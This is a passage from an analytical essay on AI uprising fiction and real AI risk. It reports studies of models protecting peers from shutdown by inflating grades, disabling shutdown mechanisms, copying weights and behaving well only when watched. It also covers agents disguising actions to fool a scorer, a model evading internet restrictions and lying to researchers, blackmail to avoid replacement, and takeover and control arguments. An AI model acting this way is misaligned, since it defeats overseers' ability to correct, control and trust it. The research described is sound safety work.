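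A biological attack would also leave an AI with the same supply problem as a robot war, because a pandemic severe enough to end human resistance would leave power stations and chip plants without staff. A system that planned that far ahead would have a strong reason to wait until robots could do the work. The supply problem would not restrain a system with a short-term goal, or a person who used AI to make a weapon.

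## Whether humans and machines form two sides

In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), Ultron expects machines to outlast humans. A real war between the two would require AI systems to act as one party, their aims to conflict with those of people in general, and people to mostly stand together. Even Marvel's stories don't meet all of these conditions, since the Vision and Jocasta turn against Ultron, and Stark builds him without telling most of his team.

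It may not be clear who belongs to which side. Eden points out that "singularity" can mean either that superintelligent machines appear or that people become superintelligent by merging their biology with technology. Such people would be hard to place in a war between biological and artificial life.

### AI systems that protect one another

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) provides the closest thing to evidence of solidarity among AI systems. In its test, a model works at a fictional AI company, where it has to grade another model or look after a server that holds the other model's weights. If the first model does its job properly, the other will be shut down. Nobody asks the first model to prevent this, and it is only told how well the two have worked together in the past.

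All eight models in the study sometimes protected another model. They raised its grades, disabled its shutdown mechanism, graded honestly only when they thought people were watching, or copied its weights to another server. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly peer in 99.7 per cent of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent of trials, and once changed the date on the file so it would qualify for transfer. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

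The models protected even uncooperative peers, though less often. Knowing about a peer also made most of them more likely to resist their own shutdown. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 1 to 31 per cent.

According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the cause could be "something resembling AI solidarity" or a general reluctance to harm other agents. A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, makes the second explanation more likely. It replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rates of protection for humans and AI did not differ significantly. If the models favoured their own kind, they should have protected the AI more.

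The replication confirmed that models protect trusted peers more, but it did not reproduce the exact rates. Some of its figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran that model, so the 99.7 per cent rate is not a stable property of the model.

An agent that supervises another is useless to a company if it hides the other's failures, even if it does so out of misplaced kindness. Developers can check for this by planting known failures in the work and seeing whether the supervisor reports them. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues proposed a test of this kind in 2023, partly to catch a model that colludes with a copy of itself.

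### Copies and rivals

Copies of one model have better reasons to cooperate than rival models do. The copies share whatever lasting tendencies training produced. Each can also predict the others from what it would do in their place, so they might choose the same plan without discussing it. Rival models may have different goals and would have to bargain.

A simple game shows why prediction matters. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, gave two models 10 points each in every round. Each model could put some of its points into a shared pot, which grew by 60 per cent before the two split it equally. If a model contributes C points and the pot receives T points in total, its payoff is:

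(10 − C) + 1.6 × T / 2

A model gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so a selfish model that takes the other player's choice as given should contribute nothing. But if the other player is a copy that will make the same choice, the total contribution T is twice the model's own contribution C. Its payoff is then 10 + 0.6C, so even a selfish model should contribute everything.

The models followed this logic only some of the time. Long and Teplica told GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 that each was playing against itself, although they were playing each other. The table shows how this changed their average contribution per round, compared with being told that the opponent was "another AI agent".

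| Instructions to both models | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own points | +3.0 | +3.3 |
| Put the common good first | −2.3 | −0.4 |

With reworded instructions and no request for reasoning, all four differences shrank to about half a point or less. In one case, though, four real copies of Sonnet 4 playing together with cooperative instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more when they knew who they were playing. These are older models in a game with nothing at stake, so the results mainly show that the effect of meeting a copy is hard to predict.

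More capable models don't necessarily cooperate more. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less over repeated games. Copies of a model may also fail to recognise each other. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson et al., 2024) found that none of the models tested could consistently pick out their own answers from a set.

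Agents can get around this if they have a way to identify themselves. In the Hugging Face attack, METR found that some agents with the same task teamed up with their "exact duplicates". Agents running on two different OpenAI models also worked together. Each of Anthropic's own incidents involved a single Claude that never tried to coordinate with other agents. The Claude agents that released malware against one another had identical weights but conflicting instructions. Having a common problem to solve therefore seems to matter at least as much as sharing weights.

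### Indifference and hostility

An indifferent system, unlike a hostile one such as Ultron, would harm people only as a side effect or because they were in its way. Ultron would attack people who posed no threat and had nothing it could use, but an indifferent system would have no reason to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known argument that indifference would be enough to kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they reason roughly as follows:

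1. Developers grow an AI through training instead of designing it, and they don't understand most of what the weights do.
2. Training rewards behaviour, so it can't reliably instil a particular motive. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, but people went on to invent contraception and sweeteners without calories.
3. A superintelligent AI would therefore probably want strange things, and a world arranged to provide them would have no place for people.
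4. It would be able to defeat humanity. It would have reason to do so because people use resources it wants and could build a rival AI.
5. Nobody could learn from the mistake, because the first failure would be the last.

They conclude that governments should ban the development of superintelligence worldwide.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that strange motives need not lead to extinction, because an AI whose values are somewhat wrong might not want to take over, or might prefer a safe deal to a risky fight. He also thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading, since developers can test an AI in many situations, look inside it and train it again. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, objects that the argument depends on a sudden leap in ability, and that the book gives too little support for this assumption. With slower progress, people could learn from the failures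 of weaker systems.

Another objection is that a superintelligence would need only a very small share of its resources to keep people alive, so even a faint concern for them might save them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued along these lines. This makes total extinction less certain, but such an AI might keep people alive in conditions they would hate.

The events of 2026 support parts of both positions. Reward hacking is good evidence that training can produce aims nobody intended. But people discovered it in systems too weak to take over, as one would expect from Collier's objection. Learning from such failures requires honest records, and METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident. The disguises were small tests meant to fool an automated scorer, not people, but investigators use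 the same records.

For current systems, the weakest step in the argument is the one from strange aims to a decision to remove humanity, because none of these systems has shown a stable goal of that kind. The argument is harder to dismiss for a far more capable system, but the book's near-certain conclusion requires every step to be likely, and several are disputed.

### Natural selection among AI systems

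Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems could become a threat even if none of them decides to turn on people. In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), he points out that natural selection can act on any population, biological or not, whose members differ, pass on their traits and do better or worse because of those traits. AI systems can meet all three conditions, because developers make many variants, base new ones on old ones and drop those that fail to sell.

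Hendrycks expects competition among companies and among armed forces to favour systems that work with little supervision, gain influence and deceive people when doing so helps them. Evolution sometimes produces altruism, often towards genetic relatives, but he thinks this would more naturally lead AI systems to help similar AI systems than to help people.

A small invented example shows how this could happen without a plan. Suppose that 1 per cent of agents are of a type that is harder to supervise but gets more done, and that each generation companies copy it 10 per cent more than the safer type. The ratio of the risky type to the safe one after n generations is:

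(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

The risky type makes up half of all agents after about 48 generations, or between 11 and 12 if its advantage is 50 per cent. But if customers, insurers or regulators give the safer type the advantage, the risky type gradually disappears.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich centre their criticism on that last possibility. In "The Selfish Machine?" (2024), they compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders choose the traits they want. Dogs evolved too, but people selected them for tameness. Boudry and Friederich think that even fierce competition could favour obedient AI, because buyers want obedience. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they began to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

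The comparison with dogs is reassuring only if developers can see the trait they are selecting for. The peer-preservation replication gives a small example of how they could misjudge it. It measured four kinds of misbehaviour at three successive stages in the post-training of a small Olmo model. The sum of their rates hardly changed, from 16.3 per cent to 17.5 and then 15.1. But copying a peer's weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. Although this is only one model, a developer who looked just for copied weights would have thought it had become much safer.

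### People against people

Humanity shows little sign of uniting against AI, because companies and states want to use it against one another. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how a small group of large companies controls leading AI research in the United States, with support from investors and government agencies. The US government regards this research as important for its military dominance. China also spends heavily on AI research, partly for military purposes. A developer or government that slows down has to worry that its rivals will continue.

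People can also use AI against their fellow citizens. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems loyal to one leader could replace many of them and make it much easier for a small group to seize power. The machines in such a coup would be obedient, so training AI to follow orders would not prevent it and might help the plotters.

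People are also divided over AI itself. Jedlička expects movements for and against it, since some people will grow attached to AI systems while others will resist what they see as a threat to their freedom. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people expecting superintelligent AI, whether or not it ever arrives. On his account, serious conflict could begin before any machine could take part as an independent side.

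### Losing control without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any AI rebelling. Its argument starts with institutions' current need for people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture depends on people to create it and pass it on. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even where nobody in power cares much about them.

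If AI does more of this work, that influence weakens. A company that replaces its staff no longer has to worry about a strike. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. The changes can reinforce one another, as companies that gain from automation use their money to influence laws, and AI-generated media make further automation seem normal. Each decision might be sensible for whoever makes it, but Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an existential catastrophe, even without a sudden leap in what AI can do. It would resemble the rise of Butler's machines more than Ultron's war.

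Jedlička mainly criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. In their account, society drifts towards disaster with hardly any opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have reacted to earlier technologies. The local opposition to American data centres supports his view. But people need leverage to oppose something successfully, and Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that people would gradually lose theirs. The criticism is therefore strongest for the early stages, when employers and governments still depend heavily on people.

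### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea of a contest between humans and AI. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the products that use them and from the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work.

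Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence does not automatically make a system powerful. People decide which accounts, machines and decisions it can control, and they can use familiar safeguards such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They want governments to prepare for many kinds of failure instead of trying to keep AI in a few hands, which they think would dangerously concentrate power.

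The Hugging Face attack partly fits this view, because ordinary security measures would probably have stopped it. But the view also depends on organisations using their safeguards, which OpenAI did not always do.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Claude later outperformed professional fundraisers, which counts somewhat against the prediction, although the donations were tiny. In the same research, AI also beat debaters, but it seems to have done so mainly by writing more and faster, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that power depends on conditions.

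The main disagreement with forecasts such as *AI 2027* is about the speed of adoption. An AI company can use its own AI for research long before hospitals or courts change how they work, so slow adoption elsewhere does not rule out fast progress inside AI companies.

### What experts estimate

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers on extreme outcomes, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The table compares two of their questions with one from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

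| Outcome in the question | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | AI researchers | 5% |
| The same outcome, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | AI researchers | 10% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | AI experts | 3% |
| The same | Superforecasters | 0.38% |

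The researchers gave a higher figure for the narrower question. Taken literally, the two figures are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Different people answered the two questions, and mentioning a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The averages, about 16 and 19 per cent, were much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

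The survey questions include "disempowerment", so they are broader than extinction and could cover the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe as well as a robot war. It would therefore be wrong to report the results as the chance that machines will kill everyone. The results are evidence that many researchers take extreme outcomes seriously, but poor evidence of how likely those outcomes are. The surveys also predate the agents of 2026 and those agents' attacks.

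Newer statements are often personal judgements. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier. The percentage describes how close the incident felt to a takeover, not the probability of one. She thinks a takeover could begin with agents secretly running inside an AI company and corrupting its security systems and future models, and she expects frontier agents to become capable of that first step within about six months.

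### How the conflict ends

Stories about AI uprisings usually end when the heroes destroy the machine. In 2026, AI companies delayed some of their own work in response to dangerous behaviour. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post "Path to Astra". In September, an agent in training got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models where these involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported.

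OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, an ability that makes such faults more dangerous.

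People disagreed about whether the whole AI industry should slow down. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers and international cooperation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the pace needed managing, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

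The pauses did not last. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the month after it had planned to launch the withheld model. A company that withholds a model but keeps its weights can still study it, train it further or release it later.

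## Uprising stories as training data for AI

Language models learn from text that includes *Frankenstein*, plot summaries of the *Terminator* films, fan arguments about Skynet and research papers on how AI might deceive its makers. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that such text makes models more likely to behave like the machines it describes. Alexander Turner set out the idea in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. He worried about nonfiction as well as stories. A model that learns to predict a blog post about powerful AI having bad goals might become more likely to adopt such goals.

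### From reading to acting

If developers give a model the role of an AI about to be shut down, its response may depend on how AIs behaved in similar scenes in its training text.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that one AI character in five is a rebel, and that a shutdown threat combined with a guilty secret is nine times as likely to appear in a story about a rebel as in one about a loyal machine. Then:

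P(rebel, given the scene) = (0.2 × 9) / (0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1) = 69%

Rebels are a minority of the characters, but the character in this scene is most likely a rebel. If post-training had reduced the starting share of rebels to 2 per cent, the probability that this character is a rebel would be only about 16 per cent.

A model can also apply general statements about AI to itself. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a company called Latent makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic, where Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had learned from published transcripts of Anthropic's research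 on deception.

Fiction in the training data may also affect a model's answers. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated which training passages had most affected particular answers. They asked a model with 52 billion weights whether it consented to being shut down, and it replied that it did not, and that it enjoyed living and learning. One of the most influential passages was a scene, apparently from Arthur C. Clarke's sequel *2010*, in which HAL's designer is about to leave him behind. Another, according to *Story Imprinting*, a later paper discussed below, was about a person struggling to survive in a desert. The model may have learned about wanting to live from writing about people as much as from writing about machines.

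### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

The hypothesis became widely known in May 2026, when Anthropic used it to explain why Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The company wrote on X that it thought Claude had learned this behavior from online writing that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Leistner, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*).

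The research behind this statement is more cautious. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
2. The behaviour was a side effect of training Claude in other skills.
3. Safety training had gaps, and in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

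They think the third is largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, whereas the blackmail test gave the model control of an email account.

Some evidence comes from a related test in which a model has a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the scene was named "Claude", but it behaved much worse when the AI had a randomly chosen name. This suggests that safety training had linked good behaviour partly to a character called Claude, and that the model associated other AIs with worse behaviour. The test doesn't show where that association came from.

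Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the expectation. They had a model write 14 million tokens of obviously fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. They trained a pretrained model on these stories and then on ordinary conversations. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than a comparison model that was not trained on the stories.

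In a larger experiment, stories combined with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding about 12,000 stories in which an AI handles criticism calmly or sets healthy boundaries reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with using the other documents alone. These new stories were not specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations, although The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) claims that their characters faced the same kinds of scenes as in the test. The result is more impressive because the model had to apply what it learned to a very different situation.

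Anthropic found that adding good stories to the training data helped, but it did not test whether removing science fiction would stop the blackmail. Good stories could correct a fault that bad ones did not cause, just as aspirin cures many headaches that were not caused by a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues write only that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction.

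Other kinds of training worked at least as well. The table shows how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resisting temptations like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more explanation of its values | about 30 million | 3% |
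| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the most efficient of these sets, a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. The set contained no stories about AI. The rates are not directly comparable with the fall from 65 to 19 per cent, but they show that a developer can largely fix the behaviour without using science fiction.

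The case against the second explanation is also weaker than it looks. Kutasov and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning was probably not the cause, because misbehaviour continued to fall during it. However, they used only tasks designed to make the model harmless, so the experiment could not show whether training on other tasks, such as programming, had made Claude more ruthless.

The researchers also do not know which features of the stories matter, and any stories about kind AIs might work. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models, and their tests cover only a few situations. They do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encourages that.

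### Models trained from scratch

In the comments on his post, Turner asked for experiments that would scatter gloomy text about AI through the pretraining data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion weights, small enough to train from scratch several times. They trained four models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI.

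The first model was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents. One model's artificial documents described AIs behaving badly, and the other's described AIs behaving well. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction passages.

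Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions about situations such as designing a successor or avoiding shutdown. Each question had one aligned and one misaligned answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the questions from texts on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. The artificial documents covered the same situations as the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote no documents for the 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer.

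| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions, while the small effect of bad examples did not. Random guessing would produce the misaligned answer half the time, so rates of 45 and 51 per cent could mean that these models barely understood the questions or had no firm tendency either way. The model trained on ordinary text was also the most biased towards answers in a particular position. Because the researchers tried both orders, that bias pulls the rate towards 50 per cent and may explain part of the gap between 45 and 31.

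After post-training, the result reversed, and the model with added bad examples chose the misaligned answer less often than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The timing seems to matter, because the reversal disappeared when they added the bad examples only near the end. In one such model, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 74 per cent before post-training and was still 46 per cent afterwards. Because 74 per cent is well above chance, this is much better evidence that text about bad AI can cause misaligned choices.

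When a prompt told the post-trained models that they were AI assistants, the rate rose from 35 to 41 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text but hardly changed for the filtered model. This is further, though smaller, evidence for the hypothesis, because reminding a model that it is an AI should matter more if it has learned what AIs are supposed to be like.

None of this isolates the effect of fiction. The filter used lists of terms to remove documents about AI in general, as well as negative ones about intelligent nonhumans such as HAL. It flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, including safety research and journalism as well as novels. If the filtered model behaves better, removing any of these could be the reason.

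Tice and colleagues separately tested fiction as a remedy. They added 5,219 out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents about AIs in dangerous situations. The researchers suggest that most of the text in a novel is about other characters, scenery and plot, and that small models may not be able to apply a lesson from a novel to a question about shutdown. Anthropic had better results with stories, but it used larger models and wrote the stories to illustrate particular values.

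The results are also limited because the models answered two-choice questions, which is much simpler than acting as an agent for hours. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and did not use the kind of reinforcement learning frontier developers rely on. Models with ordinary training can also do well on their questions. Olmo 3, an open model of about the same size, chose the misaligned answer only 15 per cent of the time after post-training.

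### Lessons from human characters

Removing every story about AI from the training data might still leave much of the problem, because models also pick up traits from human characters. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person advising another. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the adviser responds with friendly but subtly harmful advice. The trained model never gave harmful advice to polite users, but it did so in 16 per cent of conversations with rude ones, compared with 0.9 per cent for a model trained only on the harmless stories.

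A model can pick up a character's trait even if nothing the characters say reveals it. In another set of stories, the narration hinted through body language that the adviser disliked spreadsheets, although the advice was always good. After training on these stories, the open model Kimi K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent after training on stories that hinted the adviser liked spreadsheets.

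Models were most likely to copy characters who resembled an AI assistant. In one test, when told not to do something, helpful characters suddenly talked about bees and dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained model copied the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10 per cent. In preliminary experiments, using AI characters instead of human ones did not significantly strengthen the effect.

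This suggests that a model may learn little about how to behave from Ultron, who makes speeches about extinction and is nothing like a helpful assistant. HAL is much closer to the pattern that transferred, because he is polite, competent and useful until the astronauts discuss disconnecting him. A trusted butler who poisons his employer after an insult is also much closer, and a filter for AI villains would not remove his story. The researchers did not test any published fiction, however. They trained the models directly on artificial stories, and in some of their experiments the effect was much weaker when they mixed the stories with other text, as happens in real pretraining.

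A model can also learn to protect itself without training on stories. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open models on plain statements about what the word "I" refers to. Some versions learned that they were their weights, for example, and others that they were a single running process. The statements expressed no wishes, values or intentions.

When a maintainer in a test scenario proposed deleting the weights, the versions that identified with their weights refused 45 percentage points more often than the original models. The versions that identified with a running process became 52 points more likely to refuse to let it end. Both groups refused selectively. For example, models that identified with their weights usually accepted being shut down if an identical copy would carry on.

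Hao and Ho's results show that a developer could accidentally increase a model's resistance to shutdown just by describing the model to itself in a certain way. Stories may still matter, because the original models had already learned from a huge amount of human writing that most beings try to stay alive. The new statements may only have specified what staying alive would mean for them.

### Other explanations

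Self-fulfilling misalignment competes with at least three other explanations, although several could be true at once.

Gaps in safety training are the best-supported explanation for the blackmail case, because filling them reduced the behaviour so much. But a gap explains only why nothing stopped Claude, not why it chose blackmail over, say, doing nothing. The idea must have come from somewhere else, and stories and news reports about human blackmailers are both plausible sources.

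Rewards explain most of the incidents of 2026 better than stories do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to understand a scoring program, which is not a familiar plot in uprising stories, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be very persistent. Text may still play a part. In the study by Golechha and colleagues, two open models became more misaligned after training on documents about cheating, before they had earned any reward for cheating.

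A third possibility is that the models work out that misbehaving would serve their goals. A science fiction writer commenting on Transformer's article argues that AIs misbehave in fiction for the same reason as in reality, because it makes sense from their point of view. Some of the blackmailing models' written reasoning fits this. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model whose goal is to serve American interests reasons that it can't do so if it is decommissioned, and that using the engineer's affair is the most effective way to prevent this. This is almost exactly Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. But the model could have learned the argument from Omohundro, or from the many people who have repeated it online.

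Some earlier experiments don't fit well with either the story explanation or the reasoning explanation. When Google DeepMind's researchers threatened models with being wiped, the models stopped resisting shutdown, although a rebel in a story would have fought harder and a planner would have had more reason to resist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also blackmailed slightly more often when researchers suppressed its internal patterns for fiction. But models could still have learned bad expectations from stories and applied them to scenes they take to be real.

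A fairly direct test would be to train one model with safety research but without fiction about AI, and another with the fiction but without the research. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips for each of their models, which a large AI company could easily afford. There is reasonable evidence that text about AI can affect models' behaviour, but until someone runs such a test, the narrower claim that science fiction taught Claude to blackmail remains a guess.

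### Who should change what they publish

Anthropic's announcement quickly led to arguments about blame. Futurism's *Blame Game* criticised the company for blaming the internet at large for its own model's behaviour. Elon Musk asked, "So it was Yud's fault?", referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky and his warnings about AI. He then added, "Maybe me too" (Rogelberg, 2026).

Individual writers have very little influence on a model. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, or roughly 0.00003 per cent of the 500 billion tokens in the main pretraining stage of Tice and colleagues' models. The documents they added in that stage totalled 5 billion tokens, equivalent to about 38,000 such novels. A famous story has more influence than its length suggests, because people retell it in reviews, jokes and articles. But many of these already mention Skynet, so a novelist who stopped writing about killer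 robots today would change almost nothing.

AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responds in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* to critics who say that describing dangerous AI might help to bring it about. Transformer quotes the group as suggesting that the effect could even be useful, since developers could give an AI a million stories about AIs that behave well. The results so far mostly support the group. In the pretraining experiment, adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Keeping quiet about the danger would also make it harder for the public to object to it.

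AI companies are in a better position to act, because they choose what goes into a model. Transformer describes three options. A company can filter out text about villainous AI, although this may only work if the filter catches roughly 90 per cent of it. It can keep the text but label it as bad, so that the model learns to recognise the behaviour without imitating it. It can also add stories about good AI, as Anthropic has done. Labelling would let models still learn from the villains. Sermanet and colleagues' collection similarly lists bad decisions by Skynet and the Terminator with the reason each one is wrong.

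Safety researchers have a more specific reason to be careful because their publications also contain practical information. Claude Sonnet 4 recognised certain tests less than 10 per cent of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 explicitly mentioned being tested more than 80 per cent of the time. Redwood Research thought this was probably because the newer model had seen similar tests in training. Alek Westover, who works there, argues that companies should filter discussions of security measures out of training data, so that a model trying to get around them would have to work out how by itself and might make mistakes that people notice. This argument holds even if stories have no effect on a model's goals.

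A commenter on Turner's post argued that websites discussing misaligned AI have a duty to block the programs that collect training data, but admitted that no method is foolproof. That seems reasonable for test questions and descriptions of monitoring systems, which lose much of their value once a model has learned them. It would be a bad rule for research in general, because outside scientists need to read about a company's experiments to check them.

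## Effects of uprising stories on the public and on policy

At least two American presidents have watched a film about a dangerous machine and later signed a policy on computers or AI. In both cases, officials or scientists were already worried about the problem, so the film may not have caused the policy.

### WarGames and computer security

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager hacks into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. He nearly starts a nuclear war because the computer can't distinguish a game from a real war. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Four days later, he described the plot to a group of officials and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen.

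According to the writer Fred Kaplan in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". Memos, studies and working groups followed. On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed the White House directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. Kaplan considers this the first time a president or a White House directive addressed what people now call cyber warfare.

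*WarGames* is the best-documented case of a film about a dangerous computer influencing a government. Kaplan concludes that the film "directly influenced" policy. The Loop's *‘WarGames’ and cybersecurity’s debt to a hollywood hack* (2016) quotes his New York Times article, in which he says he drew on interviews with participants and papers from the Reagan Library.

The film probably made officials act sooner on a problem that was already known. An early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), has a cover note that dates the working group's first meeting to 29 August 1983, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question. The group was rewriting a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, and according to the note, including computers significantly changed the scope. Neither the draft nor the note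 mentions the film. The timing and the new attention to computers fit Kaplan's account, but the government might have updated a six-year-old policy anyway. Willis Ware, a computer scientist who advised the screenwriters, had been warning the Defense Department about intruders for years.

Members of Congress watched clips from *WarGames* at hearings on hacking legislation, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. The first federal anti-hacking laws followed in 1984. The screenings show that people used the film to argue for these laws, but not that it changed anyone's vote.

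All these measures dealt with human intruders, not with machines that turn on people. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who partly inspired the main character, believes that *WarGames* also led governments to keep more humans in control of nuclear weapons, but he cites no documents. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, told MEL Magazine that Reagan had formed his views on nuclear weapons long before he saw it. The film is good evidence that a movie can draw a president's attention to a technical risk, but poor evidence that uprising stories shape policy on AI.

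### A general's phrase and a president's film night

In 2016, General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US military, borrowed from *The Terminator* when he called the problem of AI-run machines that can kill the "Terminator conundrum". He asked how anyone would know "what is in that vehicle's mind", the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported. That August, he said that the US military had already decided to keep humans involved in lethal decisions, according to *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016).

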